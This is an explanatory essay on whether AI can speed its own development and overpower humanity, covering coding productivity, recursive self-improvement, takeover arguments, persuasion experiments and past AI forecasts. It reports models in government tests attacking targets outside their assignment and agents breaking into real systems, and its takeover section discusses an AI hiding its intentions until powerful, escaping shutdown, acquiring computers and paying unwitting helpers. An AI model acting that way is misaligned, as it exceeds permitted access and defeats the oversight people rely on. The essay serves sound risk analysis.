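In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for weak links in software by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from ones that finish a line of code to agents that work alone.

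| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI greatly increases the amount of code written, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage. This corresponds to r = −3, which makes the two much stronger complements than Kording and Marinescu assume.

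They also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

Part of the gap between code and releases may come from how the researchers measured output. AI often writes longer code than necessary, and each release may contain more improvements than before. People have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps got better. The data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use. Even so, a 17-fold increase in code is a poor guide to the increase in useful software.

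### The case for explosive growth

For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more computers straight away. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate.

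If growth did accelerate, a small change in the rate could soon have enormous effects. Suppose the economy takes ten years to double, then five, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. Ten doublings, enough to make the economy about 1,000 times larger, would take just under 20 years. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite at 20 years, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

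World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes explosive growth as depending on whether AI's ability to improve itself outweighs diminishing returns. Weak links make such growth harder, because one essential task that machines can't speed up would eventually hold back everything else. Defenders of explosive growth reply that AI could eventually do every essential task. Even if it couldn't, output might grow many times over before the remaining tasks seriously limited it.

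### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research might avoid most of these limits, because its product is software and researchers can test much of it on a computer. If AI did the research, each improvement could speed up the next. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term very differently, according to METR (2026), a group that measures the abilities of AI systems. Some apply it to any feedback, and others only to AI that improves itself without human help.

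The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that returns to research had fallen in farming and medicine.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't provided the evidence it needs. He expects progress to slow because new ideas get harder to find, some steps in research take a long time, and computing has physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in abilities such as playing chess.

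His chess example is weaker than it seems, because steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. The argument that new ideas get harder to find is better, but a large enough supply of AI researchers could still outpace the growing difficulty. To know whether it would, we need to compare how fast the supply of researchers and the difficulty grow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) attempt this comparison in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, but so have the people and computers that companies devote to research. So each time efficiency doubles, companies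 seem to need about twice as much research effort to keep improving it at the same rate.

For progress to accelerate by itself, each doubling of efficiency must therefore improve AI enough to more than double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so AI has to add about 15% to research effort for every point it gains.

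By one estimate, each additional point in an AI model's score has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a survey this year, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

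At 9%, progress would slow once companies stopped adding people and computers. Each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, but the next doubling would need twice the effort to arrive as quickly. If speed is proportional to effort, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first took eight months, the second would take 11 and the third 15.

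This estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Labour is also only part of research, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. But they think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points rather than all 16, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Two of the researchers write for METR that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

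### Experiments and easy gains

AI research also has a physical input, the computers that run its experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models and most of the rest to run experiments. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, many of them would spend their time waiting for chips. How much the shortage of chips would limit research again depends on r, this time between thinking and computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

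Higher output could also speed up further progress by paying for more computers. The world's stock of AI chips already doubles about every seven months. But chips need buildings and electricity, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI agents may also use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will work quickly at first and then leave the rest to people.

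The Decoder describes a METR test whose results are consistent with this. Programmers had made 82 improvements to the training of a small language model, which together made it 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models the improved program and up to $10,000 each to speed it up further, but they added little. The test was hard because people had already found the easy gains, and each further 1% was taking them about 16 hours of work.

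### What the developers report

AI companies' own figures suggest much faster change. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, says the company's staff have gone from writing all their code by hand to using agents that can write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, citing it, reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. These figures measure the first stage of software production, where Demirer and colleagues found by far the largest gains, so an eightfold increase in code could come with a much smaller increase in research.

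Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from half the time for models from 2025. This comparison is more relevant than lines of code, because agents may lack good judgement. But Anthropic designed the comparison and has an interest in the result.

Spending may be harder to exaggerate than productivity. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of how much the company's typical researcher uses coding agents. The daily cost rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That comes to about $150,000 over a working year, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are useful. The chart doesn't show how much faster its research has become.

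### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no automatic score. They took the questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was how to describe and control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to powerful chips. The human researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

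The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues, most of whom expected the agents to get stuck on an error they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The other AI systems they asked to review their drafts found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but the agents added caveats when they should have reconsidered their approach. In a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

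Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the study's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, were already well-known sceptics about rapid AI progress, though they published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others could check their conclusions. Companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

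Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended questions. Agents already beat people at some research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster within a fixed time. If companies can get most of their progress from such tasks, AI could speed up its own development without learning to choose good questions. Cunningham and colleagues think this acceleration would mostly improve AI's performance at tasks like coding and mathematics. Output in the rest of the economy might then rise much more slowly, because most of its work is harder to check and much of it is physical.

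## Could a smarter adversary overpower humanity despite these limits?

An AI could become superhuman at coding while the rest of the economy grew slowly, and some people think this alone could endanger everyone. To overpower humanity, a system would only have to do better than the people trying to stop it, even if it couldn't raise economic output or see far into the future.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

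AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives Yudkowsky and Soares's main prediction, which is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They argue in a chapter called "We'd Lose" that people would not win the conflict that followed. Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Intelligence can go far beyond the human level, so a superintelligence would greatly outdo us at most skills that matter in a conflict.
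2. Its developers would probably fail to give it the aims they intended, and its actual aims would conflict with ours.
3. It could gain power in many ways, such as by persuading people, making money, breaking into computers or inventing new technology.
4. Only one of these would have to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they don't claim to know how. They compare it to the chess engine Stockfish, whose moves a human opponent can't predict, although the human can safely predict losing. In chess, however, both sides start with equal pieces. Grandmasters have beaten engines that started without a knight, and an AI with no money, weapons or legal rights would start with a much larger handicap. It might reduce that handicap by acquiring tools and allies, which no chess engine can do.

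The limits on prediction and experiment weaken some of these steps more than others. They reduce how far an AI could surpass humans at forecasting wars and markets, but not at coding or mathematics. They don't affect whether the AI's aims would conflict with ours. They make new technology a much harder way to gain power, because an inventor needs laboratories, materials and time, and people might notice the experiments.

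These limits also rule out very elaborate plans. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that makes its guard use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends in human extinction. Chaos would break such a chain early on. But AI Impacts admits that few people's fears about AI depend on stories like this, and a more sensible plan would include frequent corrections, much as magnets under a pinball table could keep correcting the ball's path.

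The argument that an AI needs to succeed only once is stronger if its attempts are independent. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, so the whole plan has an 11% chance. An AI with ten independent plans like this has a 68% chance that at least one works. But the plans would probably all require the AI to avoid detection while it gathered resources. If it had only a 20% chance of doing that, its overall chance could not exceed 20%. And if people shut it down after one failure, it would get only one attempt, with an 11% chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

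### Would an AI make a better chief executive?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but doubt that it would have much advantage in long-term strategy. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas a company may not know for years whether its strategy was good. Over that time, small unforeseen events accumulate until the most sophisticated planner does no better than someone with a few sensible rules of thumb.

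Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones but see little reason to think the all-AI firm would win. A conflict with a rogue AI would be similar, because people would have their own AI tools. They could use these, for example, to prove that important software is secure or to watch other AI systems for suspicious behaviour.

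As evidence, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's scores on an army entrance test:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
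| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |

If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the chief executives of large firms score almost the same as lawyers, so the table hardly shows that long-term jobs need less intelligence. AI Impacts adds that companies also want charisma. If few people have both charisma and exceptional intelligence, boards will often settle for less intelligence even when more would help. An AI might not have to make that trade-off.

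Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 will get through 50 steps and give the learner an example of success. They wrote this in 2022, before companies trained agents that could work alone for days. Even so, the agents that wrote two rejected AI papers this year handled the technical work well but had trouble with this kind of open-ended judgement.

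One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs to find only one winning strategy, so they would have to show that none exists. Another pointed out that mathematicians and good software engineers plan years ahead, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that have nothing to do with chaos. Barak and Edelman are right that any contest would be against people with AI, not people alone. But having AI helps people only if their tools are nearly as capable as the rogue system and don't share its aims.

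### Power, trust and friction

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today can change the planet's climate with much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors. They divide the feared disaster into two stages. First an AI's abilities bring it power, and then its power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first stage, so they concentrate on giving AI safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from getting much power. Their methods include giving each program only the access its task requires, auditing its work, and installing circuit breakers that halt it automatically when something goes wrong.

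Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A more cunning system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, which researchers can tackle by examining the system's internal workings and using other AI to detect deception. But companies don't always accept costly precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media, where firms copied one another's recommendation systems with too little attention to safety and regulators were slow to act.

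The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly objects, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work together. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many engineers like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects firms run by AI to outcompete other firms in ordinary ways, rather than one AI to outwit everybody.

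His prediction is only partly reassuring, because AI could have enormous power without fighting for it if automated firms came to own most factories and employ most people. A reader of Patel's essay also notes that thousands of copies of one AI could share the same aims from the start, whereas a human leader has to win over followers with different aims.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus discusses how other people can thwart a plan. He uses the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a few advisers and relied on reports from spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people even more than Putin did, and they could deceive it too. For example, Uber and Lyft drivers have worked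 together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

Elkus is right that many takeover stories treat people as easy to manipulate and never as stubborn or dishonest. But an AI could check a spy's report against thousands of other sources, and the governments trying to stop it would also face friction. Elkus says his objections don't decisively refute the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

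### When both sides face the same limits

The outcome of a contest depends on relative advantage, so a limit that applies to both sides doesn't protect the weaker one. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, long enough to land troops in Normandy. German forecasters expected the storms to continue, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. Nobody could have forecast that break a month earlier, but the Allies only needed to forecast a day or so further ahead than the Germans.

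The Allies forecast the weather better largely because they had more reports from the Atlantic, not because their forecasters were more intelligent. An AI could likewise have an advantage over people without deeper insight. Training each surgeon takes more than ten years, but a company that has trained an AI can run as many copies as it has computers for. If it ran 100,000 copies, each as capable as a good human expert and ten times as fast, they would do as much thinking as a million experts.

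A trick that fools one copy of an AI will probably fool them all, and the copies run on computers that people own and can switch off. An AI would therefore have to hide its intentions, keep its owners' trust or find other computers before an open conflict began.

### Cortés and his allies

People who think a small force could take over the world often mention the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 600 men, and two years later he held the capital of an empire of several million people.

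Cortés needed more than his 600 men to defeat the Aztecs. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Cortés returned the next year with Spanish reinforcements and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. By then, smallpox brought by the Spaniards had killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Similarly, when Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, the Incas had just fought a civil war.

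In a 2020 essay on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that disease wasn't essential to such conquests. His best example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured the rich port of Malacca for Portugal in 1511 with about 1,200 men. People in Asia had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, so disease gave the Portuguese no advantage there. But Albuquerque took ports that his ships could supply and defend, and did not try to rule a large inland empire. People also remember conquests better than failures such as Spain's in southern Chile, where the Mapuche held out for more than two centuries.

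*Precedents for the unprecedented* cites the later division of Africa by European states, which treated its people as raw material for their own plans. It suggests that a misaligned superintelligence would treat the whole living world the same way.

These invaders were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had better weapons and ships, and often more experience of conquest. These cases show that a small force with advantages in technology and organisation can defeat a much larger one, especially when the larger side is divided, but not that intelligence alone can produce those advantages quickly.

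The role of local allies is the most worrying part of the comparison. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help Cortés against their enemies, but they ended up as subjects of Spain. A government or company might likewise give an AI weapons, money or authority to defeat a rival, and later be unable to take them back.

### Persuasion

An AI that needed human allies would have to persuade them. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They believe that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, as in forecasting.

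Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several kinds of skilled persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a person or an AI, without revealing which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

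Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, while others had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

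| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

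The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more people. The number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

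In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

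The results undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations with strangers. They don't test the prediction itself, because giving a few pence to charity isn't against anyone's interests in the relevant sense. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up £20. The rules of the experiments also made things harder for the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. They might have done better face to face, or with someone who already trusted them.

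Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, AI persuasion could still be dangerous. Con artists already persuade people to hand over their life savings. An AI no better than a skilled con artist could talk to a million people at once, and would need only a few of them to believe it.

### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the persuasion study, also tests how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. In September 2026 it reported on simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to attack those targets, so the increase could reflect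 a greater tendency to try as well as greater skill. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first. Google already uses language models to find faults in widely used free software. This works well for a large technology company that can repair its software overnight, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install the same repair, and an attacker can look for whichever organisation is slowest.

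### What a takeover would still require

Someone who breaks into a company's computers can steal from it or stop its work, but its employees don't start taking orders from the intruder. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, which took about ten days, but the attackers didn't gain control of its ships.

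Persuasion would not give an AI lasting control either. The AI would need many people to keep helping it for years while their friends, employers and governments, many with AI of their own, argued against it. A 13-point shift in opinion on a policy, most of which disappears within a year, is far short of the loyalty this would require.

An AI that combined the two abilities would be more dangerous. It could steal money and pay people who did not know who they were working for. They would not need to be loyal to it, just as most employees are not loyal to their company's shareholders. But the AI would depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips until robots could do that work, and robots are slow to manufacture. If it killed everyone before then, it would soon stop running. It could wait, but waiting would give people more time to discover its intentions.

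Causing a catastrophe is much easier than taking control, because the attacker doesn't need anything to work afterwards. It also doesn't require superintelligence. Barak and Edelman point out that Stalin and Kim Jong-un have both had nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether to report an attack. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without anyone planning it.

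Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using ordinary AI, for example to monitor whole populations or weaken democracy, than about an AI acting alone. Today's persuasive systems could already help people do this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every political party could use the same AI, the companies that supply it could influence political outcomes by deciding which positions it will argue for.

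## How well have past claims about what machines can do held up?

People have long predicted what machines will or won't soon be able to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are recent examples. Many older predictions named a date that has now passed, and people have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated machines.

### Forecasts that were too early

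In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a conference that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years. Both took about four times as long as Simon expected.

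In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who ran AI research at MIT, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both had seen early programs succeed at tasks that educated people find hard. Simon's program had proved 38 theorems from a famous work on logic. But recognising a face or following a conversation, which most children can do, turned out to be much harder to program.

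Japan's trade ministry also overestimated what computers would soon be able to do. In 1982 it began a ten-year project, costing about $400 million, to build "fifth generation" computers that would converse in ordinary language, translate documents and reason like experts. Its engineers built machines that drew logical inferences very quickly, but by 1992 these still could not do what the ministry had hoped. By then, ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that few people wanted specialized ones.

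In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was partly right about the technology, because in 2020 a Google system beat all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Besides reading images, radiologists carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and demand for scans has kept growing. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only reading images.

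### Doubts that were too strong

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and because most of the protons missed, this used far more energy than it released. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a different method. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and so on. The first nuclear reactor, which worked this way, started up in Chicago nine years later.

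In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was roughly true, though people often say he claimed computers would never play good chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He had also argued that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, and that a program without this ability would have to count through too many moves. He was right about how people play but underestimated how well a machine could play by counting through moves.

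Go has far more possible moves than chess, so it seemed that a computer couldn't win by counting through them. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat the best people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take another ten years. His program still needed a head start of four stones to beat a top professional. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves, so it didn't have to count through them all.

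### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A few famous cases can't show how often such claims are wrong. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Predicted dates for human-level AI were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The study also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within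 five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This became a well-known finding, but it was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and five people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace had spotted the error because the data were public. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions:

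| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that work.

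Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only money and hard work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind is solving the Riemann hypothesis. They say nobody can predict when a proof will come, though the problem's age suggests that one is probably not close. Some forecasters expected AI to arrive once computers reached a certain speed, often without showing that AI required no new ideas.

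*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known AI predictions, including Dreyfus's criticism. Armstrong concludes that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than expert judgement, and that every kind of prediction should be stated with more uncertainty.

### Experts who expected too little

A forecast with a probability and a deadline is easier to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both did badly on AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

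| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these four results a probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. Events that forecasters consider 10% likely should happen about one time in ten, yet all four happened. However, the results are not independent, because they all came from rapid progress in language models, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

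The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts' was 600,000 tonnes. The true figure was about 10,000, so the forecasters were not simply cautious about all technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

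Forecasters were still underestimating AI even after several years of rapid progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, which makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. The earlier leading models had solved one each, but not always the same one, so together they had already solved three.

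A larger test gave a similar result. METR measures the length of the programming tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR credited an Anthropic model with 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

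A forecast can also go wrong because of one bad assumption. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the economy. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander as saying that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Cotra had relied on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

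### AI 2027

Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a gain the story expected in 12 months would take about 18 months.

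AI 2027's predictions erred in both directions. It predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, partly because it wrongly assumed that AI was already helping programmers a good deal in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its trial, which found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

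By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the rise from its earlier estimate may come from a change in method, since the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. Its largest measured error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI. The story also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in the middle of 2026, which hadn't happened. The group grades its own work, but it publishes its figures and has reported results that count against it.

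### Do abilities come early and effects late?

Hinton's remark fits a popular theory that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change jobs, medicine and daily life. Other cases fit it too. In 2013 a leading cancer hospital in Texas announced that IBM's Watson system would help its doctors choose treatments. The hospital spent $62 million on the project, then suspended it without having used the system to treat patients. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million driverless taxis by the following year, and none appeared.

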